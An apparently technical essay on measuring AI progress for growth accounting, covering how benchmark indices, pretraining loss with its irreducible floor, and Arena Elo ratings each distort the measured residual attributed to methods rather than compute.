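The conversion preserves the ratios between differences exactly. The step from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a quarter of the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 in both the second and the third column. The last column differs by up to 1.5 points because Epoch AI had refitted the index with newer data.

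Taking logarithms of the index also makes growth appear to slow when models gain the same number of points every year. The frontier rises by an estimated 0.55 units a year on the paper's scale, or about 13 points on the published scale. If it does so for three years, starting from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the growth rate falls from 0.27 in the first year to 0.17 in the third on the paper's scale, and from 0.096 to 0.081 on the published scale. If compute contributes half of the first year's growth and the same amount each year after that, the residual shrinks by the third year by 70 percent on the paper's scale and 32 percent on the published scale.

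The remedy is to leave the index in points and treat it as if it were already a logarithm. The accounting identity then becomes

yearly change in C = k × growth of training compute + residual

where k is the number of points that one unit of log compute buys, and the residual is also in points. The paper models capability this way. Its estimate of the residual, about 0.3 of the 0.55 units that the frontier gains in a year, is very uncertain, but the share it implies is the same on both scales.

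Measured in points, recent progress looks steady and fast. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, appeared. Claude Fable 5 reached 162 in June 2026, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The individual values are less precise than the trend. In the September table, the 90 percent interval for Claude Fable 5 ran from 159 to 166, so a single year's gain of 14 points could easily be off by several points, which would make the residual wrong too.

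### Whether equal gaps mean equal progress

Growth accounting in index points assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the index. Epoch AI says this should hold in theory, so a jump from 100 to 110 is as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about do not necessarily rise linearly with the index.

The benchmark scores can't confirm that the points are equally spaced. Let E = e^C and d = e^D. The paper's formula then becomes

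score = E^α / (E^α + d^α)

which predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark. On C, the frontier gains a constant 0.55 units a year. On E, it multiplies by 1.73 a year, so each year's gain is larger than the last.

E has some appeal for growth accounting because it has a true zero, at which a model would fail everything, and its growth rate is the yearly change in C. But the unit of C is arbitrary, so the size of that growth rate is too. If C were measured in the index's published points, the same calculation would make E grow by a factor of several hundred thousand a year. Only the split between compute and the residual doesn't depend on the unit.

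The exponential is one of many possible relabellings of C, since any increasing function would fit the scores equally well if each benchmark's curve changed to compensate. Only the decision to use a logistic curve with C on the horizontal axis rules the others out. The index resembles IQ in this way, because the designers of IQ tests map ranks onto a bell curve and so decide that the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145.

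The clipped line did slightly better in cross-validation, but the logistic curve did better by 18 points on the Akaike information criterion, a standard measure for comparing statistical models. A gap that large usually counts as a clear win, but because the two tests favour different curves, they give a growth accountant little basis for choosing either one.

The choice of curve matters less for a combined index than for one benchmark, because a model near the ceiling of one test is usually in the middle of another, where the curves nearly coincide. Ignoring the spacing between models hardly changes the broad picture either, since the index has a correlation of about 0.97 with their rank order. But this correlation doesn't show that the index spaces the models correctly, because ranks are a bad measure of progress. A company that released ten small upgrades would move its best model up ten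 places, but only one place if it released just the final version.

A less visible assumption is that every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from shifting and stretching. On each one, a rise from 27 to 50 percent must represent the same gain in capability as a rise from 73 to 88 percent. Benchmarks have guessing floors, faulty questions and clusters of easy and hard tasks, so their true curves probably differ in shape. Mokken scaling drops the assumption and lets each benchmark have any rising curve, but it only ranks the models.

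An index can also require every test to have the same slope. This is the Rasch model, in which one point of ability adds the same amount to the log-odds of a correct answer on every question. The ECI doesn't have this property, because one index point adds 0.08 to the log-odds on WeirdML and 0.21 on ARC-AGI. Even a Rasch scale would measure only the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, and a model with twice the odds on mathematics questions may not be twice as good at mathematics.

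The shared curve matters most because benchmarks change along with the models. Designers aim new tests at what current models can almost do, and Epoch AI prefers unsaturated tests for the index. If progress slows by half but new tests also cover half as wide a range of difficulty, scores on each new test will climb as fast as before. To detect the slowdown, the fit has to assign steeper slopes to the new tests, and it can do this only through models scored on both old and new tests. Those models are often near the ceiling of the old test and the floor of the new one, so the links between generations of benchmarks depend on the ends of the curve, where the logistic and the clipped line disagree.

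Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes that are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty on extreme values. This may be harmless, since the formula is designed to account for differences in slope. Older tests may also look less steep only because most models in the data score near the maximum on them. But many of the newer tests involve mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models, so part of those models' rise may come from a change in what the index measures. Similarly, when researchers link the exams of successive school grades on one scale, the choice of linking method can make children's progress appear to speed up or slow down.

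In one of the paper's checks on the index, the fitted formula explains an average of 81 percent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. This supports the idea that one number captures much of what the tests measure. It doesn't support the spacing between index values, because E would explain exactly as much of the variation.

Another check refits the index 100 times, dropping benchmarks at random each time. The median pace was 0.54 units a year, close to the original 0.55, and 95 percent of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. The estimated pace therefore doesn't depend on a few unusual benchmarks. However, this check wouldn't reveal a bias that all the benchmarks share, because every random selection comes from the same pool.

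The paper also tests for gaming by comparing benchmarks on which AI companies had reported results with those on which they had not. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, equal to two to three months of progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps of that size. The result makes it less likely that companies inflated the index by training for particular tests. It doesn't rule out that designers pick tests suited to current models, since they could do so for both groups.

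Evidence from outside the benchmarks would be more useful for judging the spacing. The index predicts the logarithm of a model's time horizon well, explaining 85 percent of the variation among held-out models. Researchers obtained the time horizons separately, so this gives some reason to prefer C to most of its relabellings. But it links C to the logarithm of hours, and therefore E to hours themselves. The correlation therefore doesn't count against the view that capability is proportional to the length of task a model can do, and someone who holds that view should prefer an exponential scale.

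Users' impressions, another outside check, don't match the index. When the paper includes models from before 2023, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 1.0, but many people felt the first step was larger. The paper suggests that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made the second step feel smaller, or that sparse data may have distorted the estimates for older models. A third possibility is that equal steps on the index aren't equally impressive.

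Defenders of the index reply that scores on very different tests rise together, much as scores on different tests of human intelligence do, and that the exact shape of the curve rarely matters if every measure of AI is improving quickly. This is a fair answer for someone who wants to know which models are better or whether progress has stopped, but not for a growth accountant, because the shape of the curve determines whether the residual is rising or falling.

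Refitting the index can also change the spacing between models. Epoch AI's *Phi-2*, a page from after the change of method, lists a score of 97 for Microsoft's small model Phi-2 and 113 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In September their scores were 107 and 118. The gap between them therefore grew from 11 to 16 points, while the gap between the two anchors stayed at 20 by definition. Phi-1.5, an even weaker model, fell from 91 to 69. The new values for all three models lie within the wide intervals that Epoch AI gave in September. But an account that started with models like these would get a considerably larger residual from the newer version of the index, even though the models and their inputs had not changed.

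### Which benchmarks count, and for how much

The paper's fit uses each benchmark's average score, so MMLU counts as a single test even though it has about 16,000 questions. The paper acknowledges that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entering both would double its weight without adding any questions.

Suppose a developer's old model has a capability of 140 on both a mathematics test and a coding test with equal slopes. The new model stays at 140 in mathematics but reaches 150 in coding, so the combined index rises by about 5 points. If Epoch AI enters the two halves of the coding test as separate benchmarks, the index rises by nearly 7 points. Inputs are the same in both cases, so the difference goes into the residual. Fitting the statistical model to individual questions would solve this problem, but whoever decides how many questions to write on each subject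 would then set the weights.

Changing the weights on the benchmarks can reverse the order of the top models. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trails it by 164 to 167 on software benchmarks alone. Astra scores 170 on mathematics alone. An accountant would therefore record a lower output for Astra than the general index shows if interested in software engineering, and a higher output if interested in mathematics.

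These scores can't be used to calculate a separate residual for each field. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the calculation keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates only the models' capabilities, using the benchmarks from one field. This forces the scores in every field to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The scores can show that a model is unusually good at mathematics for its general level, or that a company's models have caught up in coding, but they can't show that AI has improved faster in one field than in another.

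As Epoch AI notes, the index measures how hard tasks are on average for AI systems, not for people, so a task's difficulty score depends partly on the models. If every developer neglects some skill, tests of that skill receive a high difficulty score, and the first company to work on it will appear to make a large advance. Part of that advance may come from applying existing methods to a neglected problem, which most readers of a residual would not count as an improvement in methods.

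### More than one dimension

A single index also assumes that models differ mainly in overall capability rather than in what they are good at. The paper's prediction errors show where this fails. On the coding test SWE-Bench Verified, the formula's predicted score was too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which requires understanding images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

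Greg Burnham of Epoch AI studied the pattern in 2025 using principal component analysis. This method finds the combination of scores that varies most across models, then the combination that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that two components explained most of the variation. The first corresponded roughly to general capability. Burnham called the second "Claudiness" because it combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

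This second dimension creates a problem for the residual. If a company moves staff and data from vision to coding, its models become better at coding and worse at vision. The index rises if the benchmark collection contains more coding than vision, and falls if it contains less. Total compute and research staff haven't changed, so the shift appears in the accounts as a change in productivity.

The obvious solution is to measure several kinds of capability separately. In August 2026 a group of researchers refitted the index with four abilities for each model instead of one. Each benchmark has its own weights on the four abilities, and strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The researchers named each ability based on the benchmarks that depended on it most: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks that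 a model works through by itself), and legacy question answering. The four-ability version predicted held-out scores far better than a one-ability version. It also included human test-takers. A single score describes them badly because most people find abstract puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions very hard, while many models show the opposite pattern.

Extra dimensions make the scale more arbitrary, however. Someone has to set two numbers by hand when there is one ability, but generally twenty when there are four, because the axes can rotate and mix as well as shift and stretch. Requiring every benchmark to give each ability a positive weight narrows the choice of axes but does not settle it. The data are also sparse, with only 6 percent of the possible scores available. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the same method produced different axes.

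The researchers added two assumptions to get a stable answer. They assumed that human experts are at least as good as ordinary people on every ability, and that each new release in a model family such as GPT is probably better than the one before, with a larger expected gain after a longer interval. Even then, four of ten runs placed 18 older or smaller models differently on the agentic axis.

The assumption about releases is reasonable for comparing models with people, but awkward for growth accounting because it builds some growth into the output measure. Scores can override the assumption where there are enough of them, but nobody has run the benchmarks that define the legacy axis on frontier models, so those models' estimates on that axis come from the assumption. A residual calculated from them would mostly reflect how much progress the researchers expected.

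## Pretraining loss

Benchmark indices depend on which tests people write and on an assumed curve that turns scores into capability. Pretraining loss needs neither, because it measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. It also has a true zero, so percentage changes in it are meaningful. But much of the loss comes from the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. Subtracting that part requires estimating its size, and a small error in the estimate causes a large error in the growth rate.

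### Nats, bits and perplexity

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability q to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln q. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 50 percent, 2.3 for 10 percent, and 0 for 100 percent. Pretraining loss is the average loss per token over a large body of text, preferably text that the model didn't train on.

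Loss is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms and in bits when computed with base-2 logarithms. One nat is 1.44 bits, and switching between them does not change growth rates. Researchers also report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss in nats. A loss of 2.0 nats per token is a perplexity of 7.4, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens.

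Perplexity is a poor output index because its growth rate depends on the unit of text. When loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9 nats per token, the logarithm of perplexity per token falls by 0.10. *zip2zip* (2025) also defines perplexity per byte. If a token averages four bytes, the same improvement lowers the logarithm of perplexity per byte by only 0.025. Loss falls by 5 percent whether it is measured per token or per byte.

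*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) provides an unusually clean case for growth accounting. Its model, Chinchilla, used the same training compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but was a quarter of the size and was trained on four times as much data. Perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, fell from 7.75 to 7.16, a 4 percent fall in loss. If compute is the only input in the account, the whole gain belongs to the residual. The true gain may be smaller, since Chinchilla's larger training set could have contained some of the test text.

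### The floor

If a document records the flips of a fair coin, even an ideal predictor loses 0.69 nats on each flip. Most text is more predictable than coin flips, but a sentence can usually continue in more than one reasonable way. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) splits the loss into two parts. The irreducible loss is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the true probability of every next token. The reducible loss is the extra loss from using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones, and only this part can shrink as models improve.

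Hoffmann and colleagues built the same split into a formula that became the standard scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the irreducible loss, or floor. The second term is the cost of having a finite model and the third is the cost of training it on finite data. If a developer divides compute between size and data in the best way, both terms shrink as the same power of compute, so

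L − E ∝ C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β)

where C is training compute. The reducible loss therefore has a constant elasticity with respect to compute, as the growth-accounting identity requires. Raw loss does not. Its elasticity is γ(L−E)/L, which falls toward zero near the floor, just as the elasticity of accuracy does near 100 percent. The better output index is the inverse of the reducible loss, and its growth rate is the yearly fall in ln(L − E).

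This requires a value for E. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) put it at 1.69 nats per token. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) fitted the same formula to 240 of the original data points, reconstructed from a published chart, and got 1.82. Each model's loss was read from the colour of its dot. Hoffmann's team confirmed that its fitting routine had stopped too early, so 1.82 is the better value, although it rests on losses accurate only to about 0.01.

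Suppose loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9 in one year and to 1.85 in the next. The table shows output growth, measured as the fall in the logarithm of each quantity.

| Quantity | 2.0 to 1.9 | 1.9 to 1.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw loss | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Loss above a floor of 1.69 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Loss above a floor of 1.82 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

The two floors differ by less than 8 percent, but measured growth is twice as high with the higher floor in the first year and more than three times as high in the second. Progress also appears to speed up with the higher floor and slow down with the lower one.

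The choice of fit affects the residual even more. The original fit implies a γ of 0.155 and the corrected one 0.178, so if compute grows sixfold a year, it contributes 0.28 or 0.32. With the original fit, the residual is then 0.11 in the first year and about zero in the second. With the corrected fit, it is 0.49 in the first year and 0.66 in the second.

The growth estimate is still uncertain under the corrected fit, because the fit's floor has a standard error of 0.03. Raising the floor from two standard errors below its estimate (1.76) to two above (1.88) raises the first year's growth from 0.54 to 1.79.

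Current models are close enough to the floor for this to matter in practice. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the loss of several open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on web text collected in August 2026. DeepSeek-V3-Base scored 0.366 nats per byte and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base scored 0.334, so the logarithm of raw loss fell by 0.09. The best estimate of the floor for this text was 0.317, within a plausible range of 0.260 to 0.334. The logarithm of reducible loss fell by 0.36 if the floor is at the bottom of that range, and by 1.08 if it is at the best estimate. At the top of the range, the floor equals the newer model's loss, so growth is infinite. The team had to cap the range there because its fits to smaller models allowed floors as high as 0.352, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base and Kimi-K2-Base had already scored below that.

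More careful curve fitting may not help much. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for versions of the scaling law that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. When they extrapolated these versions to much larger training runs, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146.

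The floor also depends on the formula. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to models trained on program code. The 2022 formula gave a substantial floor, while a newer one, Farseer, gave a floor near zero. The paper defends the low floor by pointing out that a long enough passage usually occurs only once in a dataset, so only one continuation follows it. But such a passage can still have several plausible continuations, and a model tested on new text has to allow for all of them. If the floor were zero, growth in the example's first year would be 0.05 instead of 0.39 or 0.81.

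Some comparisons hold despite this uncertainty. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) compared two designs for models that handle both images and text. Lowering the assumed floor reduced every estimate of how fast loss falls with compute, but on the mixed image-and-text data, the same design's loss fell faster at every floor tested. A growth accountant may therefore be able to tell which of two methods makes better use of extra compute without knowing how fast either improves output.

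### Whether the gap between developers closes

The choice between loss and its logarithm also affects whether a developer appears to be catching up. Suppose two developers both start with a reducible loss of 0.4 nats. Each year, the frontier developer spends more on compute and halves its reducible loss. The other has a fixed budget and cuts its reducible loss by a quarter a year, through cheaper hardware and better methods that both developers share. The gap between their losses peaks at 0.125 nats after two years and shrinks to 0.02 after ten. Over the same ten years, the ratio of their reducible losses rises from 1 to 58.

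*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this contrast. It calls a metric "meek" if the gap between two developers eventually closes even when one developer's compute grows at a faster exponential rate, and "mighty" if the gap doesn't close. Every metric with an upper limit is meek, because both developers approach the same limit. Given reasonably smooth growth, a metric without an upper limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Negative loss is therefore meek, because it has an upper limit, while the negative logarithm of reducible loss is mighty, because it rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute.

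One argument for using the logarithm extends the 2023 model of Schaeffer and colleagues, in which an answer is correct only if every token is. If the reducible loss per token is R, the chance of getting all T tokens of an answer right is about e^(−RT). When errors are rare, the error rate is close to RT, so halving the reducible loss halves the error rate. This takes about 90 times as much compute with the 2022 exponents and about 49 times with the corrected ones. Someone who values each halving of the error rate equally should use the logarithm, which shows the frontier developer's lead growing, but for someone who only needs a fixed task done almost perfectly, the cheaper developer catches up. Like the 2023 model, this one assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful for long answers in which one mistake leads to another.

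Fogelson and colleagues conclude that analysts have to decide which scale matches the value of a capability before they interpret a gap. Growth accounting uses logarithms, which settles part of that decision, but the result still depends on the loss floor the analyst subtracts. If the true floor is 1.82 and the analyst subtracts 1.69, the measured reducible loss can't fall below 0.13. Its logarithm then has a lower limit too, so two developers who are diverging on the correct scale will appear to converge.

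### Where loss can be compared

Loss is easier to work with than benchmark accuracy when the dataset and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) stay the same. Measuring loss requires no questions or answer keys, and every token in the test text provides a measurement. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that accuracy on individual tasks varied considerably between checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training), while loss on the same tasks generally changed more smoothly.

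Loss is also informative for very small models, which would score near chance on most benchmarks. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found scaling laws in models with as few as 4 million parameters, which train in under an hour on a single chip. But this required careful tuning of the training settings. No law was visible with 4 combinations of settings at each model size, and an accurate one required 256. Tuning matters in a growth account because a badly tuned model looks like a fall in productivity.

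Different tokenizers make losses per token incomparable, because a tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces gives the model fewer but harder predictions. The usual remedy, which *Byte Language Models* (2026) sets out, is to convert to bits per byte:

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × loss in nats per token / ln 2

A model with a loss of 2.0 nats per token and four bytes per token scores 0.72 bits per byte. One with a loss of 2.2 and five bytes per token scores 0.63, so it predicts the text better despite its higher loss per token.

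The conversion is not perfectly neutral. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) calculates bits per byte for untrained models that give every token the same probability. A neutral measure would give all these models the same score, but two published tokenizers with the same vocabulary size differed by 0.88 bits per byte on English text. Among versions of one network trained on the same documents with 85 different tokenizers, bits per byte explained less than a tenth of the variation in scores on any of four benchmarks. A weak correlation is partly to be expected, because the models were similar in quality and their benchmark scores were noisy. Still, an accountant shouldn't read much into a small change in bits per byte when a developer has also changed its tokenizer.

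Outsiders usually can't compare the losses of the leading closed models. Companies publish few losses, and they seldom release the probability that the model assigned to each token of a chosen text, which is needed to calculate the loss. All the large models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured have open weights. A loss-based account of the frontier therefore has to be produced inside a company or use open models as a stand-in.

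### From loss to performance

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text, but few users want a model that only predicts web pages. Loss can serve as a proxy for capability only if models with the same loss can do the same things.

They often can, if they were trained on the same data. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) compared how loss on the training data carries over to loss on other datasets and tasks. The choice of training data determined the relationship, while model size, tokenizer and even large differences in architecture had little effect. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found a similar pattern across several model sizes and several ways of stretching a limited supply of text. All the models fell on a single curve of average accuracy on five tasks against bits per byte.

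However, the relationship between loss and performance is less regular on individual tasks than on average. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that on only 18 of them did performance improve smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, performance jumped suddenly, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse. The relationship also depended on the text used to measure loss. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, models trained on the RedPajama dataset reached good performance at a higher loss than models trained on C4, another collection of web text, when loss was measured on C4. The order reversed when loss was measured on program code.

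Pretraining loss is most reliable for measuring improvements in architecture and training technique with the data held fixed. This is a problem for growth accounting because better training data is one of the main things the residual should capture. If a developer replaces ordinary web pages with mathematics and code, its next model may solve more problems but predict web pages worse, and an account that measures output by loss on web pages will show a fall.

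Later training weakens the link further. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied weight decay in pretraining, fine-tuned the resulting models on reasoning tasks and found that the model with the lowest pretraining loss did not always perform best on them. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) offers a theoretical reason. Methods that sample many answers and reinforce or select the best ones work only if the model already gives good answers a reasonable probability, and average loss can be a poor measure of that probability.

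In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions, to improve their play on chess puzzles. For a given amount of reinforcement-learning compute, pretraining loss predicted the final success rate well. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed a similar pattern in mathematics, where longer pretraining led to better results after reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss is therefore a reasonable measure of the starting point for reinforcement learning.

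Pretraining loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, which in the chess experiments was a substantial increase in the share of puzzles that models solved at the first attempt. As compute budgets grew, reinforcement learning's share of the most efficient budget rose from 5 to 32 percent for the model with 20 million parameters. If frontier developers make a similar shift, an account based on pretraining loss will count the extra compute as an input but miss the output it produces. For example, if a developer increases its total training compute by half in a year and uses all of the increase for reinforcement learning, pretraining loss stays the same and compute's contribution rises by 0.07 at the corrected value of γ. The residual for that year is then −0.07, even though the model improved. Pretraining loss also misses progress from reasoning for longer before answering, because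 this can improve a model's answers without changing its parameters.

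## Elo ratings

Pretraining loss misses what reinforcement learning and longer reasoning add to a model. A contest between two finished models captures these gains and needs no answer key. Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, convert the results into points that track the logarithm of a model's odds of beating a given opponent. Because odds have a true zero, a gain in points is a growth rate in those odds, up to a constant factor. The odds may be a poor measure of how much work a model can do.

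### From odds to points

Elo ratings rest on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each player has a strength, s, and the odds that A beats B equal the ratio of their strengths:

P(A beats B) / P(B beats A) = s_A / s_B

If A has a strength of 3 and B has a strength of 1, A wins three games out of four. A player with zero strength would lose to everyone, and doubling a player's strength doubles its odds against every opponent. Only the unit is arbitrary, so strength is on a ratio scale. The Elo rating is its logarithm:

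R = 400 × log₁₀(s) + constant

A gap of 400 points in Elo rating means odds of 10 to 1 in favor of the higher-rated model, and a gap of 100 points means about 1.8 to 1. Elo uses the same logistic curve as item response theory, with an opponent in place of a test question.

A percentage change in an Elo rating is meaningless because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. A rise from 1400 to 1450 is 3.6 percent, but if the rating body subtracted 1000 from everyone's rating, the same rise would be from 400 to 450, or 12.5 percent. In both cases, the player's odds against any fixed opponent rise by about a third. Growth accounts should use the log change in those odds, which is 50 × ln(10)/400, or 0.29.

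In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil describe how Arena, a leaderboard for language models, multiplies its estimates by 400 and adds 1000. They call this rescaling "purely cosmetic" because it doesn't change the predictions. Growth accounting still requires knowing the base of the logarithm. With a multiplier of 400, a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1 if the logarithm is base 10, but only 2.7 to 1 if it is natural. Confusing the two conventions changes the measured growth of strength by a factor of 2.3, but not the shares attributed to compute and the residual.

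Measured strength also depends on what counts as a contest. A player who wins 60 percent of single games wins 65 percent of best-of-three matches, so a 70-point Elo lead becomes a 106-point lead. For the same players, growth measured in matches is about 50 percent faster than growth measured in games.

### Chess

Ord notes that papers sometimes describe chess programs as improving only linearly, in contrast to AI in other fields. Their progress has been roughly linear in Elo points, which makes it exponential in strength. A program that gains 50 points a year for twenty years, rising from 2000 to 3000, multiplies its odds of beating a fixed opponent by 316. If compute accounts for 30 of the 50 points each year, the residual is a constant 20 points a year, or 0.12 in the logarithm of strength. If we took the logarithm of the rating itself, growth would appear to slow by a third, from 0.025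 to 0.017 a year.

Draws limit the range of the Elo scale because the best chess programs hardly ever lose from the normal starting position, even to a better program. Suppose the stronger of two programs wins 2 games in 100 and draws the rest. Counting a draw as half a win gives it a score of 51 percent and a lead of 7 Elo points, whereas discarding the draws gives it infinite odds of winning because it lost no games.

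Organisers of computer chess tournaments get around this by starting games from unbalanced positions. If the stronger program then wins 20 games, loses 5 and draws 75, its lead is 53 Elo points. A growth accountant who switched to the new format midway would record a sudden improvement even though neither program had changed.

### How votes become ratings

Arena applies the same method to people's preferences. It began in 2023 as an academic project called Chatbot Arena and later became a company, LMArena, before taking its present name. As *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes, a user types a request, reads answers from two models and votes for the better one before the site reveals the models' names.

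*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) explains how votes become ratings. Each vote is a row of data with +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for every other model. A logistic regression finds the model strengths that best predict all the votes. Arena's first version instead updated ratings after each contest, as chess federations do. That suits human players, who improve or decline, but a released model usually stays the same, so fitting all the votes together makes better use of them.

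On November 22, Arena (2026) listed 427 models with 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, 7 more than Gemini 4 Argon. Under the chess convention, a 7-point lead means voters would prefer Carbon to Argon 51 percent of the time. They would prefer Carbon 55 percent of the time over the fifteenth-place model, which was 34 points behind it, and 78 percent of the time over Granite 4.1 8B, a small open model rated 1,305.

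Many of the rating gaps between the top models are smaller than the margin of error. In early September, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking report from a Chinese technology site, listed Claude Fable 5 at 1,507 ± 5 after 27,189 votes and Claude Opus 4.6 at 1,505 ± 4 after 72,099.

### Why the scale moves

Suppose voters can't tell two models' answers apart on half of all prompts, and choose at random. On the other half, they prefer each new generation to the one before by 3 to 1. The new generation then wins 62.5 percent of all votes, a gain of 89 Elo points. Across two generations, the odds on that second half are 9 to 1, so the newer model wins 70 percent of all votes. That is a gap of 147 points, less than the 178 expected from adding two gains of 89. The newer model can't win more than 75 percent of votes against an old one, however good it becomes, so the gap in direct contests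 can't exceed 191 points.

The fitted ratings therefore depend on which models are compared with each other. If Arena retires old models, comparisons between distant generations disappear, and the fit relies more on comparisons between neighbouring generations. Measured progress over several generations then rises even though no model has changed. Arena reweights the votes so that frequently shown models don't dominate the fit, but this can't remove the effect, because the Bradley–Terry model doesn't describe such voters correctly.

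The rating gap also depends on the choice of prompts. If only a fifth of prompts separate the models, the same 3-to-1 improvement adds 35 points instead of 89, and if three-quarters do, it adds 137. If 40 points per generation are attributed to compute, the residual is −5 points in the first case and 97 in the second. As models get better at everyday requests, the share of prompts that separate them probably falls, which slows progress on the leaderboard. In November 2025, Arena introduced a separate ranking based on the most expert 5.5 percent of prompts, which it said separated models more sharply.

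Arena also revises its method. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in July 2025 it strengthened its filter for repetitive prompts, which removes about 10 percent of votes. In May 2026 it started counting votes from contests inserted into ordinary one-model chats. These chats contain longer and harder prompts, but counting their votes introduced two new biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena added a correction for each bias and warned that scores would shift as it included older votes.

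A model's rating can change after release even if the rating method stays the same. Arena rated Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 at 1,500 in an earlier snapshot, but the rating had fallen to 1,493 by late November. A growth accountant should take all ratings from the same date, much as economists avoid mixing old and revised figures for national output. This removes the effects of revisions, but not the effects of changes in what users ask.

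Voters also respond to presentation. Li and colleagues added the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists to the regression. Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most frontier models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

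If Elo ratings are not corrected for answer length, a developer can raise its measured productivity by training a model to write longer answers. But the correction may also remove real improvements from the account, since a good explanation is often longer than a bad one. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that separating the effects of length and quality would take randomized trials.

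### The Leaderboard Illusion

Developers can also influence ratings through what they submit. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million contests involving 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies tested many private versions of a model and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

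Ratings are noisy, so picking the highest score among several versions of a model inflates the result, even if the versions are identical. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice and got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. They also ran a simulation but reported its result inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

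In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the simulation's gain depended on an arbitrarily chosen spread between versions. It estimated that a company that tested 50 versions with 3,000 votes would gain about 11 points, and that this gain would fade as new votes came in. It also pointed out that the two ratings of the same model had overlapping error ranges.

The estimate of 11 points is plausible for noise alone. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a rating is about 6 points, and the best of 50 identical versions would on average score about 14 points too high. But versions usually differ, and a real difference in how much voters like them persists. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points, the best of 27 is on average 30 points above the mean, about the gap between first and eleventh place in November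 2026. LMArena considers it good that developers can find their best model this way. This is a problem for growth accounting because the best model for winning votes may not be the best for other work, and the residual rises whenever a developer tests more versions.

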